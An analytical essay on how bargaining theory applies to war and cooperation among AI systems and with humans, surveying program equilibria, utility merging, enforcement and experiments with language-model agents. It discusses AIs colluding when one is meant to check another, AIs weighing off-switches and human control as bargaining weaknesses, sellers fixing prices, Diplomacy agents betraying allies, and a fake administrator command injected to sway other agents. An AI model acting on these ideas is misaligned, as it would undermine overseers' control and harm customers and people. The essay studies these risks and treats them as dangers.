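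A concession can shift the balance of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give up some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, largely because it expected him to use them to press for more. The two sides then fought a destructive war. AIs could face the same problem with computing power, which they might use to fight as well as fight over. An AI that gave up half a cluster to keep the peace would be weaker if its rival later demanded the rest.

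Attacking first may also improve a side's chance of winning. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. With costs of 0.1 each, A will hold off only if its share is at least 0.65, and B only if A's share is at most 0.55. No split satisfies both, so although both would gain from an agreement not to attack, at least one would have a reason to break it. Fearon thinks cases this extreme are rare, and that a first-strike advantage more often narrows the range of splits both sides prefer to fighting, which makes other obstacles to agreement harder to overcome.

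In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language-model agents played a repeated game in which they gained from mutual restraint but might also gain by striking first. They often went to war early, and adding a third agent raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. The increase is a reason to be cautious about applying a two-sided model to a world with many AIs.

### Indivisible prizes

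Rivals can compromise even over a prize they can't divide. Suppose only one of two AIs can control a satellite, control is worth 1 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to a fight. They can't split the satellite, but they could hold a lottery that gives A a 60% chance of getting it. The lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is more than either can expect from a fight. Fearon mentions that Mafia families apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Rivals can also pay each other or trade one issue for another, so he doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars.

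Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If A loses the lottery, it gets nothing but can still expect 0.5 from a fight, so it has a reason to reject the result. A lottery therefore works only if something holds the loser to the result. AIs may face this problem less often than states do, because computing time and money are useful for almost any aim and easy to divide.

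### Two systems that both want a fair deal

Bargaining can also fail because there are too many acceptable deals. In the first example, both sides would accept any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7. But if A has committed to taking no less than 0.65, and B to conceding no more than 0.55, they will fight, even though each demand falls within that range. Each may have committed before it knew of the other's commitment. Clifton warns that a greater ability to make binding commitments doesn't solve this problem and might make it worse.

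Agents that would gain from peace can fight even when neither is greedy. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes systems that both look for a reasonable agreement but use different rules to decide what is reasonable. Two AIs from different developers could face this problem when negotiating how to run a joint project.

| | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
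|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Plan 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A insists on Plan 1 because its standard is the largest total, while B insists on Plan 2 because its standard is an equal split of the gains. If neither gives way, both get nothing.

B would do better to take 3 than to hold out and get nothing. But an agent that always gives way invites others to exploit it, so a habit of refusing unfair offers can leave it better off in the long run. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AIs could pick up such a habit from training that works like natural selection, or from imitating people who have it.

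People from different societies divide money differently. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites research in which Western students' average offers were usually 42–48%, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. It also cites a review in which most studies found less cooperation between people from different cultures than within one culture, but it treats this as weak evidence because people may simply trust strangers less.

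More intelligence might not help, because the two AIs would also have to choose a method for settling disagreements about fairness, and any method will favour one of them. Good intentions are not enough either. The American and Soviet governments would both have regarded a nuclear war as a catastrophe, yet they came close to one in the Cuban missile crisis. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) proposes agents that can change their standard of fairness to suit the circumstances. In the example, B might accept Plan 1 if it recognised A's rule as an honest attempt at fairness. But if A is equally flexible, they still have to settle who gives way.

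This argument shows that fair-minded agents can fail to agree, but not that they often will. The danger is smallest between copies of one model, which normally start with the same standard. Models from different developers may also have similar standards, since they learn from much of the same text. If their standards differ, the developers might find it easier to agree on a common one now than their AIs would later. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that developers don't yet know which standard would favour their own system, so they have less to argue about.

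### War with humans and war between AIs

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict between humans and AIs about as powerful as humans. He argues that such a conflict would be unusually likely to end in war.

He expects AIs and humans to disagree about who would win, because they have no earlier wars to learn from and nobody knows how to turn an AI's test scores into a chance of victory. They may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Some people may put their own chance of winning close to 100% because they cannot imagine a machine as a real opponent. He also expects power to shift quickly as AIs gain abilities, sometimes in sudden jumps, and perhaps faster still once AIs improve other AIs. Some concessions would shift power too. For example, an AI that agreed to an off-switch would be weaker in every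 later negotiation.

Goldstein's third concern is how a war would escalate. In his table of payoffs, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side shows restraint, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to show restraint too. Human enemies often gain that confidence from focal points, which are obvious places to stop, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. These work best when they apply to both sides. AIs may have no civilians or cities to protect, so they may have little to gain from a rule that protects human ones.

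None of this gives a probability of war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. Goldstein's analysis is better read as a list of factors that would raise or lower the risk.

The concern about power shifts carries over best from war between humans and AIs to war between AIs, because one AI can jump ahead of another just as it can jump ahead of humans. The information problem carries over in part. AIs would also have no past wars with each other to learn from, but models with similar training may well interpret evidence in similar ways, and they need not share the human tendency to underrate machines. Missing focal points seem less of a problem, because two AIs may both have weights, backup copies and data centres, and each can offer to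 spare the other's.

A reader of a forum version of Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that it treats humans as one party and AIs as another. Goldstein replied that his argument needs only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with states. He acknowledged that he had not settled whether AIs would unite.

One of his proposals is to build AIs with many different architectures, to make it harder for them to act together against people. But AIs that think differently would be more likely to misjudge each other's strength or disagree about what is fair. The proposal might therefore make a joint attack on people less likely but fights among AIs more likely, and those fights could damage networks and power supplies that people also need.

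## How AI systems could make agreements hold

Rivals can replace a fight with a lottery only if something makes the loser accept the result. Wei Dai gives the example of two countries, A and B. Both know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9 and that the war would cost each country $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead. A takes over B on a roll of 1 to 9, and B stays independent on a 10. Each side has the same chance as in a war and saves $1 trillion, so both prefer the die.

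But suppose the die comes up 10. A could still win a war with probability 0.9, so if B is worth more than about $1.1 trillion to it, A attacks anyway. B then has only a 1% chance of staying independent, because it must win both the roll and the war. B could instead surrender at once and be compensated for the 10% chance it gives up. But once A controlled B, it could take the compensation back.

Both deals fail because nobody can enforce them. Dai thinks this problem holds back human cooperation more often than disagreement over terms does. In a large company, for example, everyone might gain from an agreement to stop shirking and infighting, but nobody can hold people to it. He expects AIs to have better options. They might read each other's programs, merge into a single system, or hand the decision to a machine they build together.

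### Programs that read each other

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program to choose on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a program for this game that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise, as Oesterheld recounts in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018).

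Suppose A and B both submit this program, and the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both programs cooperate, so each player gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching to another program, so the pair is what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. The players cooperate even though they meet only once and no court enforces the agreement.

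The weakness is that the two programs must match character for character. Adding a comment to one of them makes both defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs, according to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) warn that a population of such programs would split into incompatible cliques that all defect against one another. A program could carry a list of others to cooperate with, but somebody would have to work out beforehand which programs belong on it.

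A more flexible program could simulate the other one and copy its choice. If both do this, each simulation starts another and neither program reaches an answer. Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise runs the simulation. If that probability is 5%, two such programs go through about 20 levels of simulation on average before one cooperates outright. Each level then copies the choice below it, so both end up cooperating. A program that always defects gets an average payoff of 1.2 against this one, compared with the 3 it would get by cooperating.

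With three players, the number of simulations can grow exponentially. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that if each program usually simulates both of the others, each simulation starts almost two new ones on average.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues replace simulation with proof. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. No program can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because then there is no proof that a defector will cooperate.

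Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Mutual defection may seem just as consistent with that rule, but cooperation follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem states that if a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P itself. The argument has four steps.

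1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot."
2. If P had a proof, FairBot would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. This follows from FairBot's code, so the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true."
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
4. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that the second step assumes a proof exists only for the sake of argument, and then works out what the program would do. The step is therefore not circular, though it may look that way.

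Unlike programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, FairBots can cooperate when they are written in different programming languages and, within limits, when they use different proof systems. For a selfish player, FairBot's drawback is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

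Real programs cannot search for proofs forever, but the argument still works if they search only up to a high enough limit on proof length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked results of this kind with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. They also settled how a program that defects unless it can prove the other will cooperate fares against one that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect. That question had been open since *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), which argued that even single games between such programs are poorly understood.

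Duclaux and colleagues then studied programs with only partial information about each other. Two AIs might similarly have no information about each other except that they belong to the same model family. In the simulated prisoner's dilemmas, programs with more information about each other could sustain more cooperation. This is a concern when one AI is supposed to check another, because their cooperation would be collusion. Developers might make this harder by limiting the information the AIs can get about each other.

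### Reading a neural network

FairBot's behaviour follows from a few lines of code, but nobody knows how to work out a language model's behaviour by reading the billions of numbers it depends on. Paulson compares expecting AIs to coordinate by reading each other's source code to expecting humans to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. Coordinating this way would require far better interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

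An AI might instead copy another AI and run the copy in various situations to see what it does. Paulson doubts that this would be much easier, because the AI would have to contain the copy safely, which is as hard for AIs as it is for people. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, adds that AIs may have a wider range of goals and ways of thinking than humans do, which could make it harder for them to predict each other.

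An AI that could read another AI's code perfectly would still need to know that the other AI actually runs that code. The theorems assume that it does. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, for example, assumes that each side can fully see the other's true operating procedures.

Dai answers such doubts with an argument that doesn't depend on any one mechanism. He argues that developers, or competition among AIs, will eventually explore far more possible minds than biological evolution did, and that some of those minds will be far better at coordinating than humans. Because coordinating well is a competitive advantage, he expects both developers and competition to select for it. A critic replied that natural selection doesn't simply favour cooperators, because an organism does even better if it takes the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Dai answered that he means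 cooperation with some mechanism that makes it mutual.

His argument makes it plausible that AIs could eventually solve the problem, but he gives no date, and developers who worry about collusion can select against the ability. A company also has more reason to want AIs that work well with their own team than AIs that can make secure deals with a rival company's AIs.

For small decisions, two AIs can also get around Paulson's objection by each handing the decision to a short program that both can read, so that neither has to understand the other's weights. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can work with such programs. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was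 right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

The researchers then had agents built on the Chinese model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each agent could see its opponent's previous program before writing a new one, and the programs could read each other's code while playing. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple programs that reciprocate cooperation. The programs read their opponents' code much less after the first round.

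The experiment shows that models can understand and write programs of this kind, but it is weak evidence that reading code made them cooperate. The game lasted ten rounds, which gives players a reason to reciprocate even without reading code, and reciprocal strategies are common in the text that models learn from. In a less familiar game about collecting coins on a grid, simulated competition eliminated the agents told to cooperate and those told to deceive, leaving only those told to maximise their own score.

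### Merging into one system

An agreement between two AIs needs enforcement because both still exist afterwards and may want different things. If they merged into one system, neither would be left to break the deal. In *trade or merge?* (2008), Dai compares two AIs to two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that managers and employees serve the owners. Dai suggests that AIs may find merging much more attractive than companies do.

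The standard proposal is to combine the AIs' utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes more. If *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub> are the two functions and *w* is the weight on A's, the merged system maximises

*w* × *U*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*) × *U*<sub>B</sub>.

Suppose A and B both want the same computing cluster. A's work mostly needs memory and B's mostly needs processors, so they lose little by sharing.

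| Use of the cluster | *U*<sub>A</sub> | *U*<sub>B</sub> | Merged utility with *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Shared | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| All for B | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With equal weights, the merged system shares the cluster. If A would win a fight for the cluster with probability 0.6 and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 1, A could expect 5 from a fight and B could expect 3. Both would do better by merging with equal weights. But if A's weight were 0.8, the merged system would use the whole cluster for A's work. B would get nothing, so it would rather fight than agree to that weight.

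Choosing the weights therefore brings back the bargaining problem. The scale of the numbers matters too. If B multiplies all its numbers by ten, its preferences are unchanged, because it still ranks every option and every gamble the same way. But with equal weights, the merged system would now assign a score of 5 to giving everything to A, 38.5 to sharing and 50 to giving everything to B. B therefore has a reason to overstate how much it cares, and A needs a way to check.

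Later events can also upset a compromise. Suppose that after the merger, a discovery makes A's work ten times as productive, so that *U*<sub>A</sub> is 100 if A's work gets the whole cluster and 70 if the two share. With equal weights, the merged system drops B's work. The two AIs could plan for some of these events when they set the weights, but not all.

### Merging when beliefs differ

Two AIs may also disagree about what will happen. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if two parties share beliefs, any plan that cannot be improved for one without hurting the other maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that this no longer holds when their beliefs differ.

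In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan. A robot that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights, cannot give both of them an expected utility of 27.

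The best plans shift the owners' weights as evidence comes in. The robot multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what the robot has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gave a red cake a probability of 0.9 while Bob gave it 0.1, then a red cake leaves their weights in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, and the robot gives Alice the whole cake. In effect, the merged system settles a bet between its makers. Whatever the colour, one gets 30 and the other gets 0, whereas an even split would have given them 40 in total.

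If two AIs merged on these terms, the one whose predictions turned out worse would lose influence over the joint system. Critch and Russell note that the benefit depends on both parties being willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled. If the loser still exists as a separate agent, it has the same reason to back out as A had when the die came up 10. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) also assumes that each party knows what the other believes, but rivals might prefer to hide their beliefs.

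*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) argues that two AIs that are rational by the usual standard might agree to merge only if the resulting AI is not. Dai later suggested that AIs would adopt decision-making methods that survive merging, but he had not worked out whether any known method does.

### Whether there is anything to merge

The mathematics assumes that each AI has a utility function it can hand over. Paulson finds it increasingly plausible that AIs won't have explicit utility functions, in which case saying that they could merge seems little better than saying that humans could. Ngo similarly argues that even if a very capable AI behaves as though it were maximising something, its values may be spread through its neural network in a form that nobody can write down.

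Dai replies that the AIs would only have to isolate the parts of their networks that encode their values, not write those values down. A joint system could then aim for a weighted average of those parts' outputs. If an AI's values were too entangled with the rest of it to isolate, he expects it to lose out to equally capable AIs without this problem, because they could merge and coordinate better. He also thinks self-improving AIs will probably end up with an explicit statement of their values, since it would protect them from manipulation and gradual changes in what they want.

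These replies are about what AIs might become under competition. They don't show that anyone can separate a present language model's values from its other abilities, or that a model has one stable set of values to separate. The third reply also applies only to AIs that are free to redesign themselves.

If AIs could merge, it would matter a great deal for people. Robin Hanson has argued that humans could live safely among far more capable AIs if the same laws protected both, because the AIs would need those laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai replies in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs that can merge don't need law to keep the peace. Dai also argues that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could not merge with one that doesn't accept human control, so it might lose out to AIs that can combine freely.

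### Building a successor together

Two AIs that can't combine their existing networks might still build a new system together and give it their resources. Dai regards this as a form of merging that requires no utility functions, and loosely compares it to two people raising a child. The AIs would also avoid some of the difficulty of inspecting each other, because each would only have to inspect the new system and watch it being built.

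The transfer is risky because A might hand over its resources while B keeps its own. Dai proposes building the penalty into the successor. If only one of them transfers its resources, the successor acts exactly as that one would have, so neither loses anything by going first. If both transfer, the successor follows the compromise.

One objection is that each AI must be able to verify that the other has permanently given up its resources. Checking this could take a lot of effort, and may be impossible if the two are far apart. It is even harder with software, because an AI could secretly keep a copy of itself and some money.

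The AIs would also have to make sure that the successor pursued the compromise. If they trained it the way people train language models now, they would face the same problem as human developers, because good behaviour in training doesn't prove that a system has the intended aims. An AI that couldn't verify the successor's aims would have little reason to hand over everything it has.

### Trusted third parties

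Humans usually rely on a third party to enforce their deals, such as a court or a bank that holds the money. A third party could also enforce a deal between two AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in one of two ways.

It could enforce a contract under which a player that defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 3. Like a large enough fine, this payment makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does. It also protects the cooperator, which still gets 3 if the other player defects.

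The third party could also act as a mediator that chooses a move for any player that asks. If both players ask, it cooperates for both. If only one asks, it defects for that player. This has the same effect as Tennenholtz's exact-copy program, but the mediator only needs to know which players asked, so no one has to read any code.

Ngo objected that AIs may be harder to punish than people. A person's body makes it difficult to hide from the government or act anonymously, but a program that can copy itself anywhere in the world could break an agreement and disappear. Dai answered with the same general argument about the range of possible minds. A more practical answer is to make each AI deposit money or computing time before the deal begins, so that the third party can punish a cheater without having to find it. This would not work for an AI with nothing to deposit.

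*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts and mediators on language models and compared them with repeated play and reputation. The researchers used six models from 2024 and 2025 and four games in which each player gains by not cooperating. They told each model to maximise its own points. In the contract and mediator versions, every model proposed an agreement, the models voted, and they then played under the winning proposal.

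The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the share after a simulation in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced the others.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After higher scorers spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners also shown | 23% | not measured |
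| Reputation, with only partners' own record shown | 32% | not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Given the uncertainty, the order of repeated play and mediation could be due to chance, but the gap between 7% and 80% is too large for that. The models were also fairly good at designing agreements. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning got 114% of the gain that universal cooperation would have brought over universal defection, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 56%. A share above 100% is possible because contracts move points from one player to another.

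The last column also bears on the worry that competition will favour AIs that defect. Competition did favour them when none of these arrangements was in place, and the less selfish models died out. Repeated play, mediators and contracts all made competition favour cooperation instead, and repeated play did so without any enforceable agreement.

For contracts and mediators, though, Tewolde and colleagues built the enforcement into the rules. Once the players accepted a contract, the game made the payments, and no model could hide its points or refuse to pay. The results show that models can write and use agreements that somebody else enforces, but not whether they could enforce agreements themselves.

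### What AIs could use today

The mechanisms that work now rely on something outside the AIs. Two companies' agents can sign a contract that a court will enforce, or leave a deposit with a payment service. They can also each submit a short program to a server that neither controls, and let the programs read each other's code and decide. Agents can sign their messages too, as they did in the July 2026 incident, but a signature only proves who made a promise.

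The more ambitious mechanisms need tools that nobody has. To use FairBot's method, language models would need to prove how a large neural network will behave. Merging requires a way to find and combine the networks' values, and building a joint successor requires a way to verify a newly trained system's aims. Very capable AIs might invent these tools, but no one has yet observed the abilities this would take.

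This makes some agreements much easier to enforce than others. Courts, banks and cloud companies will help AIs keep a deal to share a cluster or deliver goods on time, but they will not knowingly enforce one to deceive the AIs' owners or seize power from people. For now, AIs making that kind of deal would have to rely mainly on the expectation of meeting again. That expectation was enough to sustain considerable cooperation in the repeated games of Tewolde and colleagues, but it gives little protection when one betrayal could decide everything, as in Dai's war.

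## Experiments with AI agents whose interests conflict

Researchers have tested language models in many games in which each agent gains by not cooperating with the others. Hammond and colleagues divide failures among several AIs into three kinds. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same aims choose incompatible actions, as the two versions of GPT-3.5 did in the driving experiment. Conflict, which by their definition need not involve fighting, occurs when agents with different aims fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although people want them to compete.

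Conflict and collusion call for opposite remedies because the same restraint can help in one experiment and do harm in another. Agents that take less than they could will keep a shared fishery alive, but sellers that hold back from cutting prices make their customers pay more.

### Sellers that could fix prices

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) reports an early experiment in which two sellers run by GPT-4 had to maximise their long-run profit. The sellers exchanged no messages, but they soon charged more than competing sellers would.

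In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) used newer models from four developers in a market with four sellers. The sellers set their prices simultaneously in each of 200 rounds. They can see everyone's prices from the last 20 rounds but cannot communicate. If all four compete, the price is about 1.33 and each earns 0.08 per round. If all charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20. But a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 and leaves them with 0.08 each, so every seller has an incentive to undercut.

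Lee ran each market 20 times. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit that perfect price-fixing would have brought, four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72%, and four copies of a small DeepSeek model captured 24%. Four copies of GPT-5 Nano earned less than they would have by competing, mostly because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

High prices don't prove that the sellers had anything like an agreement. In the standard theory, sellers keep prices high without a contract by punishing anyone who undercuts them. After round 30, however, Claude responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only 18% of the time, and Gemini only 22%. Both models always opened far above the competitive price, came down for a while and then mostly stopped adjusting. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, where it had started.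 That was so far above the monopoly price that each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing, yet the agents described a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes. A habit of leaving prices alone would explain these results better than skill at collusion. Lee also used each developer's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models may price differently.

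Price-fixing can also be easy to disrupt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with open models, mainly DeepSeek-R1. Two sellers told to care about long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one of them cared only about the short run, and to 7% when one had less data on its rival's past prices. When more sellers with the same long-run instructions were added, the markup rose to 36% with three sellers, then fell to 11% with four and 3% with five.

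Lee's four Claude sellers, by contrast, charged an average of over 40% more than the competitive price. The two markets have different rules, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but high prices can evidently last with four sellers.

What an agent can see also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Agents could keep prices high when they saw the full figures for recent rounds, including their rival's prices, and chose a new price each round. They moved towards the competitive price when they saw a summary of their own profits and changed their pricing plan only every 25 rounds. The two arrangements differ in several ways, so it is unclear which difference mattered most. But a company could apparently make its agents less likely to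 keep prices high by changing the information it gives them, without changing the model.

### Sharing something that can run out

GovSim, a simulation from 2024, was an early test of how AI agents share resources. Five copies of one model share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that each agent privately decides how much to take each month, and what remains then grows back. Hammond and colleagues report that the best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most of the failures occurred because the models could not work out the long-term effects of taking too much.

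*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in an orchard where a picked apple grows back only while other apples remain nearby. Each team was five copies of one model. The copies could not talk to each other, and each saw only its own score. A team played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map, and the researchers tested each model on three maps.

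Every team eventually stripped the orchard. Opus 5.5 kept it going much longer than the other models because its agents realized they should wait for apples to grow back. But its orchard lasted longest in the second trial and ran out sooner in later ones. From the third trial on, almost all its agents concluded that the others would take whatever they left, and one wrote in its notes that "saving apples for regrowth rarely pays."

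These five agents were copies of one model and understood the problem, but they still failed to hold back as a group, as one would expect when each copy pursues its own score. Each model was tested on only three maps, so the exact differences between models are uncertain.

Guo and colleagues also tested the teams beside a polluted river. Apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, but an agent cannot pick apples while cleaning. With nearly every model, fewer agents shared the cleaning as the trials went on. The notes suggest this happened because agents that saw others cleaning decided to rely on them. Such an agent saw only the apples it had picked, so it could credit its own picking for a good result that depended on the others' work.

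One possible way to prevent this is to train agents on the results of the whole group. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained this way and reports tests of a small version at several stages of training. In one game, agents could keep their money or contribute to a common fund, and nobody could punish those who kept it. Average contributions peaked at 81% after 100 training steps, then fell to 31% by step 150. In another game, agents could also give to their own team, and the pool that benefited all eight agents never received more than 1%. Training for teamwork may therefore produce loyalty to a team without much concern for anyone outside it.

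When agents using the same model managed a fishery, they asked for between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable quota at every stage, and the stock never collapsed. But the developers had told them the quota, which gave every agent the same obvious rule to follow, while the agents in the orchard had to discover how fast apples grew back and guess what the others would consider a fair share.

### Groups that mix models

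In practice, agents will often deal with models from other developers. Guo and colleagues put one agent from each of five models into the same games: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and three models with public weights. In the river game, Claude kept cleaning even after two of the others had almost stopped. The mixed team picked more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one, but Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies, while the models that cleaned the least gained the most.

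In the orchard, the mixed team ran out of apples as quickly as the teams without Claude, and Claude's agent soon stopped waiting for apples to grow back. One agent can clean a river for everyone, but it cannot stop four others from eating the apples it leaves. One cooperative model is therefore less able to rescue a mixed group the more the result depends on everyone taking part.

Price-fixing requires nearly all sellers to take part. The table shows Lee's results from mixing the four models. The second column gives the share of the possible gain from price-fixing that the sellers captured, and the third gives the average share for the same models in single-model markets. A negative figure means the sellers earned less than competing sellers would have.

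| Sellers | Mixed market | Same models apart | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 76% | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 48% | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 52% | 16 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 29% | 1 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 32% | 3 of 20 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 4% | 2 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 40% | 5 of 20 |

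Across all markets, mixing made no clear difference. Lee describes the drop in the market with one seller of each kind as significant, but it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for seven comparisons. The results in the last column are more conclusive. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices from settling in nearly every run, while prices in markets without GPT settled in at least 14 of 20 runs.

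The models shared the gains unequally. In Lee's mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini pulled prices up but earned less than partners that undercut it by a few cents. A self-interested agent might eventually stop, but Gemini usually kept its price the same.

*Institutional AI* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about mixing models. As Lee summarises it, the study tested pairs of sellers run by GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 90 runs under each set of rules. Pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

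Goldstein proposes building AIs with many different architectures so that they find it harder to act together. Keppo and colleagues found that a large and a small language model kept prices 21% above the competitive level, nearly as high as two equal models did. The large model set the price and the small one followed. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program, which learns prices by trial and error and uses no language, reduced the markup to between 2% and 8%. Buying language models from several companies may therefore not provide enough diversity to prevent collusion.

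### Alliances and betrayal

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) explains that players negotiate in private and that their promises are not binding. They need allies to make progress, but only one player can win.

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France in 20 games of Diplomacy against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral. Models made promises, schemed and betrayed one another without any training for the game. Larger models generally scored higher. OpenAI's o3 was one of the two best, and other players remained friendly towards it even when it had a large army.

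Those friendships may have held o3 back. With negotiation, o3 scored only 0.65 points more than Kimi K2, a gap that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers banned messages, the gap grew to 3.1 points. They suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. Kimi K2 may instead have gained more than o3 from being able to talk.

They also tested how easily one player could win over its enemies. Every other power started out seeing Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one round of messages to change their minds, with 20 trials for each method. Lies and apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator command, inserted into Turkey's messages, succeeded about as often as the best of these methods and changed the other players' attitudes more than twice as much.

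An alliance of AIs could thus have a weakness that human alliances lack, because an outsider might break it by sending one member a well-chosen piece of text. But the players that received such text were all copies of Mistral-Small, another small model, and stronger models may be much harder to fool.

### The prompt, the last round and the chance to talk

A few sentences in the prompt can change how aggressively a model plays. In Diplomacy, Mistral-Small originally ordered its units to stay where they were 59% of the time. That fell to 24% with a prompt that described holding still as a sure way to lose. With the same prompt, Devstral-Small went from winning 3 of 10 games as France to winning 9 of 10.

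It is less clear whether a prompt can prevent collusion. *Institutional AI* found that telling agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. Keppo and colleagues, however, report that GPT-5 Mini responded to a prompt to avoid collusion. The studies used different markets and wordings, so a company could not rely on such a prompt without testing it on its own agents.

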